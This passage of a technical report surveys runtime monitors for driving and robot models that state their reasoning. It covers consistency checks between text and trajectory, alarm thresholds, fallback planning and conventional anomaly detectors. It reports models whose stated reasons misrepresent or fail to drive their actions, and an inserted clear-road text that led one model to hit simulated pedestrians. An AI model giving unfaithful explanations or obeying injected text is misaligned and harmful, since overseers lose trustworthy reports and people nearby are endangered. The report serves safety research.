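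The researchers expected the benefit to appear in rare situations. They used Gemini to edit hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes, then counted how often the reasoning and the trajectory both responded properly and were consistent with each other. Their planner succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. The difference is five scenes versus three, which could easily be chance.

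The new planner's trajectory responded properly to 21 of the hazards, but in 16 of those scenes the reasoning either missed the hazard or didn't account for the response. The planner was apparently steering from the images without help from the text.

A comparison of Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 provides better evidence that training can strengthen the text's influence. The later model had additional reinforcement learning, partly to make text and action agree. In *VLADriveBench*, a text about a stationary car shortened R1's path by 0.07 metres and the later model's by 0.39 metres. Manalu and colleagues found that negating the decision in the text, or replacing it with one from another scene, affected Alpamayo 1.5 much more than R1. They say the two models differ only in the additional training, but according to *VLADriveBench*, 1.5 also has a stronger language component and more training data. The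 reinforcement learning may therefore not explain the whole difference.

Training a model to reason about alternatives doesn't necessarily make its reasons better founded. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) studied models that reconsider a driving decision by reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The training mainly changed how often the models chose each action, rather than tying their reasoning more closely to the images.

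Another approach is to make the planner follow the stated decision. *Commit2Drive* treats the decision as a constraint on the trajectory and reports that this greatly reduces inconsistencies between the two. In MindDrive, an earlier model used for comparison, different stated decisions led to nearly the same trajectory. Such a constraint can make the decision a real cause of the motion. But the reasons given for the decision could still be a rationalization, and the car would then carry out a poorly founded decision more reliably.

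## What happens after an alarm

A consistency monitor only outputs a verdict, so engineers have to decide beforehand how the car should respond. The right response depends on how quickly the verdict arrives and on how serious and long-lasting a mismatch must be to raise an alarm.

### How late the verdict arrives

Alpamayo 1.5 can produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Yu and colleagues measured how long their monitors took to check one:

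| Monitor | Median time per verdict | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 0.002 s | 3 cm |
| Lane data, Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Lane data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 52 m |
| Lane data, Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 424 m |

Qwen's verdict arrives long after the 6.4-second plan it judges has ended. DeepSeek is usually faster than that, but one in twenty of its verdicts took more than 12 seconds. Running many copies of a slow judge in parallel would let the car check every plan, but each verdict would be just as late.

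Most of the delay comes from the text the judges generate before they answer. Qwen generated an average of 4,757 tokens (words or parts of words) per verdict, and DeepSeek 691. Jev is fast because it generates no text, but it was the least accurate of the four judges. The most accurate, Opus 5.5, ran through a batch service that doesn't report the time per query, so its speed is unknown.

A monitor's verdict can still be useful when it arrives late, because consecutive plans overlap and a mismatch in an old plan may also be in the current one. Yu and colleagues leave open how often a monitor needs to check.

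### Strict thresholds and repeated flags

By default, the monitor raises an alarm when the judge scores a pair 1 or 2 out of 5. For Opus 5.5 with lane data, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Alarm at a score of | Inconsistencies caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 or lower | 21 | 4 | 84% |
| 3 or lower | 25 | 17 | 60% |
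| 4 or lower | 26 | 51 | 34% |

The strictest setting is a poor choice for Opus, since it misses 14 more inconsistencies to avoid three false alarms. It makes more sense for Qwen, which raised 2 false alarms instead of 16 but caught 11 inconsistencies instead of 23. Across the four judges, the strictest setting had a precision of 77–88% and caught 27–42% of the inconsistencies. Yu and colleagues tried the thresholds on the same pairs they used for scoring, so the best setting for other drives may differ.

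A monitor can also wait to see whether a mismatch lasts, because a new plan may replace a bad one before the car has carried out much of it. The researchers tested this with Qwen on the 92 pairs that had enough earlier plans, 25 of them inconsistent. The counts again follow from the published percentages:

| Alarm rule | Inconsistencies caught (of 25) | False alarms (of 67) | Precision | Recall |
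|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan flagged | 22 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Two plans in a row flagged | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Three plans in a row flagged | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Two of the last three flagged | 19 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Requiring two flags in a row removed 14 of the 16 false alarms but lost seven real mismatches. Requiring a third flag lost four more real mismatches and removed no more false alarms. The two-out-of-three vote was worse than a single flag, probably because it can raise an alarm over earlier plans when the current one is fine.

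Part of the gain in precision may come from inconsistency in the judge's verdicts rather than from the car's behavior. Qwen's output is partly random, so it can give different verdicts on nearly identical plans. Requiring a second flag filters out some of the resulting false alarms, but not those caused by a systematic error, such as Qwen's overly literal reading of "stop".

The two-flag rule may also lose less recall in use than it did in the test, which scored each rule at a single moment. If a mismatch began with the plan being scored, the two-flag rule missed it, even if it would have raised the alarm one plan later. With a judge as fast as Jev, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.4 metres during that delay.

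### Matching the response to the alarm

Let p be the probability that an alarm concerns a plan that would do harm. Let b be the harm that a response prevents in that case, and c the harm that it causes when the plan was fine. Responding is worthwhile if

p × b > (1 − p) × c

The value of c is close to zero for logging a plan for later review, so almost any alarm justifies logging it. The value is large for hard braking on a motorway, because the car behind may not stop in time.

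The precision in the tables above can't be used as p, because most mismatches are harmless. By the earlier calculation, even a perfect consistency monitor would have a p of about 27% on these pairs. If only 1 plan in 1,000 were unsafe, p would be less than half a percent, and a response would have to prevent about 270 times as much harm as a needless one causes to be worthwhile. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but hard braking probably wouldn't.

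Yu and colleagues recommend strict thresholds for costly responses such as a fallback manoeuvre, and loose ones for cheap responses such as logging. Planning again would fit in between:

| Response | Suitable alarm | Time available for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Log the plan for review | score of 4 or lower | hours, so a slow judge that gives reasons is fine |
| Plan again | score of 2 or lower | a fraction of a second |
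| Stop or pull over | score of 1, or two flags in a row | a fraction of a second |

Replanning takes little compute, but the car already does it ten times a second, so an alarm has to trigger something more, such as sampling several plans and comparing them. Before stopping in response to an alarm, the car needs to check separately that the location is safe, so that a poor explanation doesn't make it stop on a railway crossing.

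### Turning repeated errors into rules

Engineers can also use logged errors to improve the monitor. In her thesis, Gilpin explored this with a small test car, turning errors that recurred and had an explanation into new rules for the monitor. If this works reliably, engineers have fewer rules to write by hand.

A rule learned from repeated errors comes too late to prevent the first one, which is acceptable if the car bumps into a box but not if it hits a pedestrian. Repetition also shows that an error is systematic, but not that its explanation is right. A monitor whose knowledge base classifies hamburgers as animals will repeat that mistake every time, and a rule learned from it would make the mistake harder to find. Finally, a small test car encounters few kinds of situations, so success in those tests doesn't show how many false alarms the new rules would raise in traffic.

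### Keeping fallbacks open while a model reasons

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) changes the planner to allow for the time a language model takes to assess an anomaly. Its system, AESOP, uses a fast detector to decide when to call the slower language model, and makes sure the robot still has somewhere safe to go when the answer arrives.

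The fast detector converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this with stored embeddings from normal operation. The simplest score is

s = −max_i cos(e_i, e_t)

where e_t is the current embedding, e_i is a stored one, and the cosine is higher the more similar they are. The score is therefore high if nothing in the robot's experience resembles the current scene. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the level that 95% of normal observations stay below.

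The anomaly detector is conventional, and the reasons come from a language model. The model receives a description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, such as landing in a nearby field. It assesses the danger, then either picks a fallback or lets the robot continue.

The planner allows the language model up to K time steps to answer. At every step, it computes a normal trajectory and one recovery trajectory for each fallback. The recovery trajectories must be identical for the first K steps. After the detector raises an alarm, the robot keeps every recovery trajectory feasible until the answer arrives, which in practice means slowing down.

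Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time if the language model answers within K steps and the robot moves as its equations predict.

In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the planner brought the drone to the fallback that the language model had chosen 100% of the time. A planner that kept fallbacks open but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after the danger was detected succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the language model chose the right fallback. The proof already implies the 100% result, so the test mainly shows how much ignoring the delay lowers the success rate.

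A separate test, on written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet, measured the decisions themselves:

| Model | Dangerous anomalies that led to a fallback | Harmless anomalies that led to a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning first | 82% | 28% |

Written reasoning made GPT-4's decisions more accurate but slower. When the researchers queried the models over the internet from the drone's onboard computer, GPT-4 with reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1. The simulation had allowed 1.5 seconds. GPT-4 with reasoning made the best decisions but was far too slow for the planner as tested, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would often have abandoned a delivery for no reason. Newer models may combine speed and accuracy better.

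The researchers also flew a real drone with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the slow model. The drone landed on a red box among harmless clutter, and diverted to a blue box when another drone was on the red one. When both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the slow model correctly let the landing continue. These flights show that the parts work together on a real drone, but they covered too few kinds of situation to estimate an error rate.

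Each false alarm from the fast detector also slows the robot down. In CARLA, a version that embedded camera images raised false alarms on 5% of normal observations. When its stored experience left out the routes on which the anomalies appeared, the rate rose to 57%, because it treated new scenery as an anomaly. Detectors that used text descriptions of the objects didn't have this problem. But with every version, as with Kimbrell and colleagues' uncertainty-triggered logic, an ordinary school bus on a clear morning might never trigger the reasoning.

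### Choosing the action that matches the plan

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison between text and action to choose what a robot arm does next. It starts from a VLA that writes out the steps of a task and then produces the movements. In one example, the written step is to pick up the soup, but the arm reaches for the cream cheese.

Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup".
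2. The program draws several action sequences from the same model, each lasting until the model would write again.
3. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
4. A vision-language model compares the outcomes with the written step, and the robot carries out the sequence that matches best.

Suppose each sequence achieves the written step with probability q, independently of the others, and the comparison is always right. With n sequences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 40% and five sequences, that is 92%. In practice, sequences from one model tend to share mistakes, so the gain will be smaller. If the model never produces the right movement, drawing more sequences doesn't help.

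Wu and colleagues tested the method on an extended version of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The method improved success by 8% on tasks like those in training, and did up to 15% better than earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways. The advantage grew with more training data, which fits the explanation that a better model produces better candidates.

The researchers use "faithfulness" to mean what this report calls reasoning-action consistency. The selection does give the text some causal influence, though, because the text now helps determine which movement the robot makes.

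The method relies on a correct written plan and good predictions. For familiar tasks in one of the training sets, all the plans were correct, and most failures came from the movements. In the simulated tests, the predictions came from parallel copies of the simulated environment. Both requirements are harder to meet in driving. A third of the Alpamayo texts that Yu and colleagues examined were unreliable, and a car would have to predict what other drivers will do.

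### Training the planner to keep a commitment

*Commit2Drive* builds the agreement into the planner during training. Its model outputs a commitment, which consists of a speed decision (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as stopping within 16 metres. A fixed rule infers the decision from any trajectory. A final speed below 0.5 metres per second counts as a stop, a change of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing down or accelerating, and anything else counts as keeping speed.

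A planner trained only on recorded drives can ignore such a commitment. Each recorded scene comes with one decision and one trajectory, so the planner can learn to produce the trajectory from the scene alone. The researchers therefore added a trajectory for each other safe and legal decision by keeping the recorded path and changing the speed along it. The planner then needs the commitment to determine which trajectory to produce.

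On ten simulated routes, the new model's stated decision and planned trajectory disagreed in 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive, the model the researchers started from. The effect on driving is less clear. The new model successfully completed 55.9% of the full set of 220 routes. MindDrive completed 46.6% when the researchers ran it, but its developers had reported 55.1%.

A stated decision also applies only briefly, because the model plans again at every step and can output a new one each time. As a result, the car's actual motion over the next 2.5 seconds differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, so an investigator who read "keep speed" in the log would know the car's plan at that moment but not what it did next.

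The researchers point out that the fixed rule could also work as a runtime monitor that flags the remaining mismatches, but they didn't use it that way in their tests.

### When the enforced reason is wrong

Making the planner obey the stated decision helps only if the decision is good. *Commit2Drive* includes a comparison that shows this. The researchers gave two planners either the expert driver's decisions or decisions predicted by a model, then checked how often the planned trajectories would have hit something in recorded traffic within three seconds:

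| Planner | Frames in which it followed every decision it was given | Collisions with the expert's decisions | Collisions with predicted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on several decisions per scene | 99.0% | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| Trained only on the expert's decision | 32.4% | 1.08% | 1.16% |

With the expert's decisions, the planner that followed decisions more closely had fewer than half as many collisions as the other. It had slightly more with predicted decisions, but that difference could be chance, since the second row comes from a single training run. The firmer result is that switching to predicted decisions raised the first planner's collision rate by 0.81 percentage points and the other's by only 0.08. The other planner was partly protected because it followed the decisions less closely.

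MindDrive shows how much damage enforcement could do. When its stated decision and its trajectory disagreed on recorded drives, the researchers used the expert's behaviour to determine which was wrong. In 71% of the conflicts it was the decision, and in 13% it was the trajectory. In the remaining 16%, both were apparently wrong. Forcing the trajectory to follow the text would therefore have corrected 13 plans in every 100 conflicts and spoiled 71. (A plan counted as wrong if it differed from the expert's, so not all of the spoiled plans would have been dangerous.)

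The inserted clear-road text that led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit pedestrians in simulation showed the same danger.

Whether to make the action match the text therefore depends on which is more reliable. The robot arm's text was nearly always right and its movements were more often wrong, so it made sense to choose movements that fit the text. For MindDrive, a mismatch should lead to a closer look at the scene, since the trajectory is more likely to be right than the text.

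### Whether acting on alarms reduces harm

None of these studies shows that acting on explanation-based alarms makes a vehicle safer. Yu and colleagues tested their monitors on recorded pairs of text and trajectory, so no alarm changed how the car drove, and they say their results can't answer this question. AESOP does intervene while the robot is moving, but it raises alarms for unfamiliar scenes, not faulty explanations. *Commit2Drive* doesn't raise alarms.

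The study by Wu and colleagues comes closest, because comparing text with action changed what the robot did and more tasks succeeded. But the tasks were simulated manipulation tasks, and the researchers measured success rather than harm. A method that completes more tasks could still break more objects when it fails.

Another experiment in *Commit2Drive* shows that reliably carrying out interventions doesn't necessarily improve a car's driving. The researchers added two safety rules, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions, which could overrule the model's decision. In one run over ten routes, the rules issued 7,375 decisions and the planner carried out 7,372 of them, but the driving score was 51.6 with the rules, compared with 53.1 without them. Ten routes are too few to conclude that the rules made the driving worse, and the experiment wasn't meant to measure how good the rules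 were.

A direct test would run the same car through the same simulated scenes with the monitor's alarms connected and disconnected, and count both collisions and needless stops. It would also need a third condition in which the car responds just as often but at random moments. A car that keeps slowing down may have fewer collisions simply because it drives more slowly, so only a comparison with random alarms would show whether the explanations contributed anything.

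## What explanations catch that conventional detectors miss, and the reverse

Conventional anomaly detectors work without explanations from the system, and many are fast enough to check every plan. Explanation-based monitors are harder to build and often slower, so they are worth building only if they catch bad decisions that conventional detectors miss. Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on unsafe driving plans, but it is small, and the strength of its evidence depends on what each detector measures.

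### Images that a network cannot rebuild

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe SelfOracle, which measures how unfamiliar a car's camera images are. It works in five steps:

1. Engineers train an autoencoder on images from ordinary drives. The network compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code.
2. The program calculates the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.
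3. It fits a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, to the errors from ordinary drives.
4. Engineers choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε, and the program sets the threshold θ so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it.
5. As the car drives, the program averages the last few errors and raises an alarm if the average exceeds θ. The averaging prevents a single odd frame from triggering an alarm.

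In one example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065.

That rate applies only to driving that resembles the ordinary drives. In 72 simulated drives, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. But rain, snow, fog and darkness also caused many false alarms. With one steering network and a looser threshold, SelfOracle raised an alarm in 149 of the 196 stretches of driving that led to a failure, and in 304 of the 2,274 that didn't, so two thirds of its alarms were false. Its false alarm rate was 4% in normal conditions and 13% in unfamiliar ones, where the car often still drove well.

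SelfOracle also never receives the car's steering or planned trajectory. If the car makes a mistake on a road that looks ordinary, the reconstruction error stays low until the mistake changes what the camera sees.

### Networks that disagree

Another kind of detector estimates how uncertain the driving network is. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests two ways to do this. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times on the same image, randomly switching off some of its units each time. Both methods use the variance of the predicted steering angles as the uncertainty score.

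If five networks all steer 2 or 3 degrees to the right, the score is low. If one steers 10 degrees left and another 15 degrees right, at least one of them must be wrong, and the score is high. The score can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, such as one they learned from the same wrongly labelled images.

An ensemble of five small steering networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image. The same method would need far more computation with a model like Alpamayo, because the car would have to run several copies of a 10-billion-parameter model.

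### Internal signals and changing plans

Recent detectors for robot arms look for signs of failure in a VLA's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an action. According to *SAFE* (2025), the activations of failing runs cluster in one region, a "failure zone". In one run, the activations stayed outside this zone until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it. SAFE's detector learns from both successful and failed runs.

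Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failed runs by combining two scores. The first is the distance of the current activations from those in the training data:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of current activations just before the model's output, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. With a single activation, D would be the number of standard deviations between that activation and its average. The program calculates D² for each future step in the plan and uses the largest value.

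The second score measures how much the robot's plan changes between updates. Like the motion check in Sentinel, it compares the overlapping parts of consecutive plans, but it needs only one sample of each. Suppose the old plan had the arm at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three steps, and the new plan has it at 10, 9 and 8. The average gap is 3 centimetres. The program divides this by the distance the new plan covers, 2 centimetres, to get 1.5. It then smooths the score heavily, giving each new value a weight of only 10%, because a single change of plan may be justified.

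The monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. On six real tasks with two robot models, changes in the plans revealed jerky motion, while the distance score was better at detecting a robot that kept retrying the same movement. The checks added 1–2% to the models' planning time. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can miss a robot that stops smoothly or ignores its instruction, because its activations and plans may both look normal.

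*Progress Probes P²* describes a monitor that estimates how much of its task a robot has completed. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) calculates such an estimate as w·z + b, where z is the list of activations and the program learns w and b from earlier runs. The monitor performed about as well as monitors that query a vision-language model, but the researchers tested it on only one robot model, π0.5. In principle, another sensor could contradict an estimate such as "80% complete". But the estimate doesn't include a reason, so a monitor can't use it to test whether the robot is doing the right task.

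*VLA-Scope* (2026) combines activations with features of the robot's actions in a weighted sum, so an engineer can see how much each contributed to an alarm, but not why the robot made its decision.

These results come from robot arms, and they may not carry over to driving.

### Physical limits

A monitor can also check motion against fixed physical limits. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Yu and colleagues cite as an example, sets formal constraints on planned motion. A simpler limit is the two-second rule, which requires a gap of at least the distance a car covers in two seconds, or 28 metres at 50 km/h.

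Such a limit applies regardless of how familiar the scene is or how good the explanation sounds. It can stop a car from driving into an object that its planner has ignored, as long as a sensor has detected the object.

But many bad decisions don't break a distance limit. A car that stops on an empty motorway for a picture of a stop sign has nothing close in front of it. To detect such a mistake, a monitor needs traffic rules and knowledge of what the objects mean.

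### ThirdEye, an anomaly detector for heat maps

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches by taking the output of an explanation method and scoring it as a conventional detector would. The explanation is an attention map, a heat map of the pixels that most affect the steering. An earlier paper, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), found such maps more useful than the camera images themselves for predicting a steering network's errors.

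ThirdEye works as follows:

1. For each pixel, the program calculates how much a small change would alter the steering angle. It does this for 20 noisy copies of the image and averages the results, because the map for a single image can fluctuate sharply.
2. It reduces the map to one number. This can be the map's average brightness, its change since the previous frame, or the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from ordinary drives.
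3. It takes the highest number in each short stretch of driving.
4. It raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold, which it sets with a Gamma distribution as SelfOracle does.

The best reason to use the maps is that they can help catch faulty networks. In one test, researchers ran a deliberately damaged steering network on an ordinary sunny road, and the car missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off. ThirdEye's score rose above the threshold a few seconds before the car left the road. SelfOracle's rose above it only afterward, because the images had looked normal until then.

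Over 349 simulated failures, the version based on changes between frames caught 99%, compared with 86% for SelfOracle. Stocco and colleagues combine precision P and recall R into a score that gives more weight to recall:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

The paper reports an average F3 of 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle. However, SelfOracle's reported F3 of 33% in severe weather doesn't match its precision of 23% and recall of 87% in the same table. Those figures give an F3 of 68%, which would raise SelfOracle's average to about 68% and cut ThirdEye's lead from 28 points to about 17.

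In the later study by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle did better than ThirdEye overall. They used 265 failures from the same three sources:

| Cause of the failures | SelfOracle, F3 | ThirdEye, F3 | Ensemble of 50, F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 92% | 66% | 100% |
| Milder weather | 76% | 47% | 90% |
| Damaged network in sunshine | 57% | 84% | 93% |
| Average | 75% | 66% | 94% |

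The choice of threshold probably explains part of the reversal. SelfOracle used a stricter threshold than in the earlier study, and its precision in severe weather was 72%, up from 23%. Grewal and colleagues also chose each method's best threshold from its results on these failures, so all the scores are likely too high.

ThirdEye still outperformed SelfOracle on damaged networks, which supports the idea that the maps contain information about the network that the images lack. The ensembles did even better, but they consisted of newly trained, undamaged networks and seem to have scored recordings of drives by the damaged ones. If so, they detected the car's awkward position rather than uncertainty in the network driving it.

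ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles, and about three quarters of its alarms were false. The F3 score barely reflects these false alarms because it weights recall much more heavily than precision.

A heat map may show that a red patch influenced the steering, but it doesn't identify the patch as a traffic light or a shop sign. It therefore can't be true or false in the way that "the light is red" can, and no lidar reading or traffic rule can contradict it. The map does provide some evidence on the last of the five tests, whether something caused the action, but only for small changes to pixels. ThirdEye doesn't use that evidence to judge a reason. It raises an alarm when the map is unusual, so it has the basic weakness of anomaly detection, which is that something unusual isn't necessarily wrong.

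### The direct comparison on unsafe plans

Yu and colleagues compared their consistency monitors with SelfOracle and a two-second rule on the 100 plans from Alpamayo 1.5 that had reliable texts. Only 9 of those plans were unsafe, so the researchers also searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes for unsafe plans with reliable texts, and kept 15.

They trained SelfOracle on about 126,000 images from other scenes and tried two kinds of autoencoder. The third column below, which isn't in the paper, shows how many unsafe plans a monitor would catch on average if it raised alarms at random, at the same rate as it flagged safe plans.

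| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Expected by chance | False alarms (of 91) | Further unsafe plans flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 1.6 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 3.3 | 33 | 4 |
| Lane data, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 1.8 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane data, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 3.8 | 38 | 10 |

The other two judges with lane data also flagged 7 of the 9, and their other counts fell within the range of the last two rows.

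Opus caught 7 unsafe plans and the simple autoencoder caught 3. This is the fairest comparison because the two raised almost the same number of false alarms. The two-second rule did little better than chance.

With so few cases, these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 94% for 7 out of 9, and from 19% to 73% for 4 out of 9. The 15 further cases showed a similar pattern, but all of them were unsafe, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. Lane data had no clear advantage in these cases, since judges with only raw waypoints flagged 7 to 9 of the 15.

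The conventional detectors were simple, too, and Yu and colleagues call both of them "simple reference points". The two-second rule raises an alarm if another road user is inside an area in front of the car that widens by up to 6 metres on each side. For a car 2 metres wide, the far end can be 14 metres across, or about four lanes, so the area will often include oncoming or parked cars. The team couldn't fairly test a stronger monitor such as ARGUS, which checks a planned trajectory against the predicted motion of other road users, because their simulator doesn't provide some of the information it needs.

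Some of the consistency monitors' advantage over SelfOracle and the two-second rule may come from the planned trajectory rather than the stated reasoning. The monitors receive the trajectory, the lane shape and the text. SelfOracle uses only camera images, and the two-second rule uses the car's current speed and the positions of other vehicles. Neither receives the trajectory, so their outputs would be the same for a safe plan and an unsafe plan made at the same moment. A useful control would give the same judge the trajectory and lane data without the text and ask whether the plan looks safe.

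The simulator may also have made detection easier for SelfOracle. When the car leaves the recorded route, the reconstructed images contain visual artifacts, which raise the reconstruction error. A car leaving its lane on a real road wouldn't produce these artifacts.

### Unsafe plans without a usable reason

The count of 7 out of 9 excludes the 8 unsafe plans whose texts the human annotators had rejected. Consistency checking after human screening therefore caught 7 of the 17 unsafe plans, or 41%.

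The conventional detectors don't need a text, so they could also have checked the other 8 plans. Yu and colleagues don't report those results, which might have narrowed the gap.

A car could instead treat every unreliable text as an alarm. With the human annotators' judgments and Opus's verdicts, this would give:

| Source of the alarm | Alarms | Unsafe plans caught (of 17) | False alarms (of 133) |
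|---|---|---|---|
| Text and trajectory disagree | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| Text is unreliable | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Either | 75 | 15 | 60 |

The combined rule would catch 88% of the unsafe plans but raise an alarm on half of all plans, and four in five of those alarms would be false. An automatic screen would probably do worse, since it would make mistakes that the annotators didn't.

### Which monitor should respond to which fault

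The table below matches eight kinds of fault with the monitor best suited to detect them. "Measured" means researchers have counted how often this kind of monitor detects the fault, and "inferred" means the match is based only on what the monitor receives and checks.

| Fault | Monitor that should respond | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Reconstruction error or an ensemble | The images no longer resemble those from ordinary drives | Measured for simulated weather, inferred for a damaged camera |
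| Unfamiliar scene | An ensemble for new scenery, a language model for familiar objects in an odd combination | New scenery changes the signals, but an odd combination may change only the meaning | Measured in simulation |
| False label | Reasonableness monitor with the object's measured size | A label implies a range of sizes | Measured on errors inserted by a program |
| Two sensors in conflict | Explanation synthesizer | It receives the reasons behind both reports | Shown in one simulated crash; choice of the right sensor inferred |
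| Wrong reason, matching action | Check of the text against the images or another sensor | The text and the trajectory agree, so a consistency monitor accepts them | Inferred; humans found such texts |
| Right reason, wrong action | Consistency monitor with lane data | The text correctly describes what the car should do | Measured: 21 of 26 mismatches caught |
| Control fault | Comparison of planned and actual motion | The text and the plan may both be right | Inferred |
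| Shared blind spot | Physical limit that uses a separate sensor | The text and the plan both omit the same hazard | Inferred |

The case for explanations is strongest when an action is wrong but nothing looks unusual. The scene was ordinary when the Waymo car met the school bus in Austin, so a novelty score would probably have stayed low. The car could pass without touching anything, so a distance limit might not have flagged the error either. The remote assistant's answer was a specific claim that could be checked, although no published test shows that an automatic monitor would have caught the error.

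Conventional detectors work better when a network fails without stating a reason, as the damaged steering network did on the sunny bend. They can also help when a false reason matches the action. Alpamayo's explanations mentioned nonexistent speed bumps in a simulator whose images differ from the model's training data, so a novelty detector might well have raised an alarm. But the alarm would have indicated only unfamiliar scenery, and an engineer would still have had to find the false claim.

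One kind of monitor can detect a control fault and the other can help find its cause. If the plan calls for a stop and the measured speed doesn't fall, a threshold on the difference between planned and measured speed is enough to raise an alarm. A model of the machine can then help determine whether the brake or the speed sensor is broken.

A shared blind spot is the hardest fault to catch for any monitor that depends on the car's own explanations. If a VLA misses a pedestrian in a dark image, its text may be "keep speed since the road is clear", and its trajectory will match. A second model that checks the text against the same image may miss the pedestrian too. Radar might detect the person, but this helps only if the monitor gets the radar signal directly rather than a list of objects that the camera software has already filtered.

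### What combining monitors gains

Suppose two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the unsafe plans and raise false alarms on shares f₁ and f₂ of the safe ones. If their errors are independent and an alarm from either one counts, then

- both miss an unsafe plan with probability m₁m₂
- at least one raises a false alarm on a safe plan with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If two monitors each miss 20% of unsafe plans and their errors are independent, both will miss the same unsafe plan 4% of the time. If each also raises false alarms on 10% of safe plans, at least one will raise a false alarm on 19% of them.

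When errors tend to coincide, the gain is smaller. With a correlation r between the misses, both miss an unsafe plan with probability

m₁m₂ + r √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

If two monitors each miss 20% of anomalies and the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, they both miss 12% of anomalies. If r is 1, they both miss 20%, and the second monitor catches nothing new. Rain on a shared camera, the same training data or the same wrong map could make their misses coincide. If the monitors tend to fail in different situations, r is negative and the second monitor adds more than it would if their misses were independent.

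The direct comparison shows how much depends on this. Take Opus with lane data and SelfOracle's simple autoencoder. The published counts don't reveal whether they flagged the same plans, but they do set limits:

| Rule | Unsafe plans caught if independent (of 9) | Possible range | False alarms if independent (of 91) | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm from either | 7.7 | 7–9 | 31 | 18–34 |
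| Alarm from both | 2.3 | 1–3 | 3 | 0–16 |

Accepting an alarm from either might therefore catch two more unsafe plans with no extra false alarms, or catch no more and add 16 false alarms. Requiring both to raise an alarm would remove most false alarms if the two produced them independently, but would miss at least four of the seven unsafe plans that Opus caught when used by itself.

Tests on robot arms show both outcomes. In a task where the robot had to cover an object, Sentinel's motion check caught only 12% of the calm failures, according to Agia and colleagues, so a language model that judges progress had plenty to add. With two conventional scores, the benefit was less consistent. Seligmann and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. The averages here are calculated from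 their results on the six real tasks with two robot models:

| Task and robot model | Changing plans | Unusual activations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The combination beat both of its parts in only three of the 12 cases, and on average it did slightly worse than the check for changing plans alone. In the kitchen task, that check was almost perfect, and adding the weaker score mostly added mistakes. Combining the scores can still make sense if nobody knows in advance which one will suit a task. It can also raise alarms earlier, because unusual activations may appear before the robot starts to move erratically. In simulation, this helped with X-VLA but not with π0.5.

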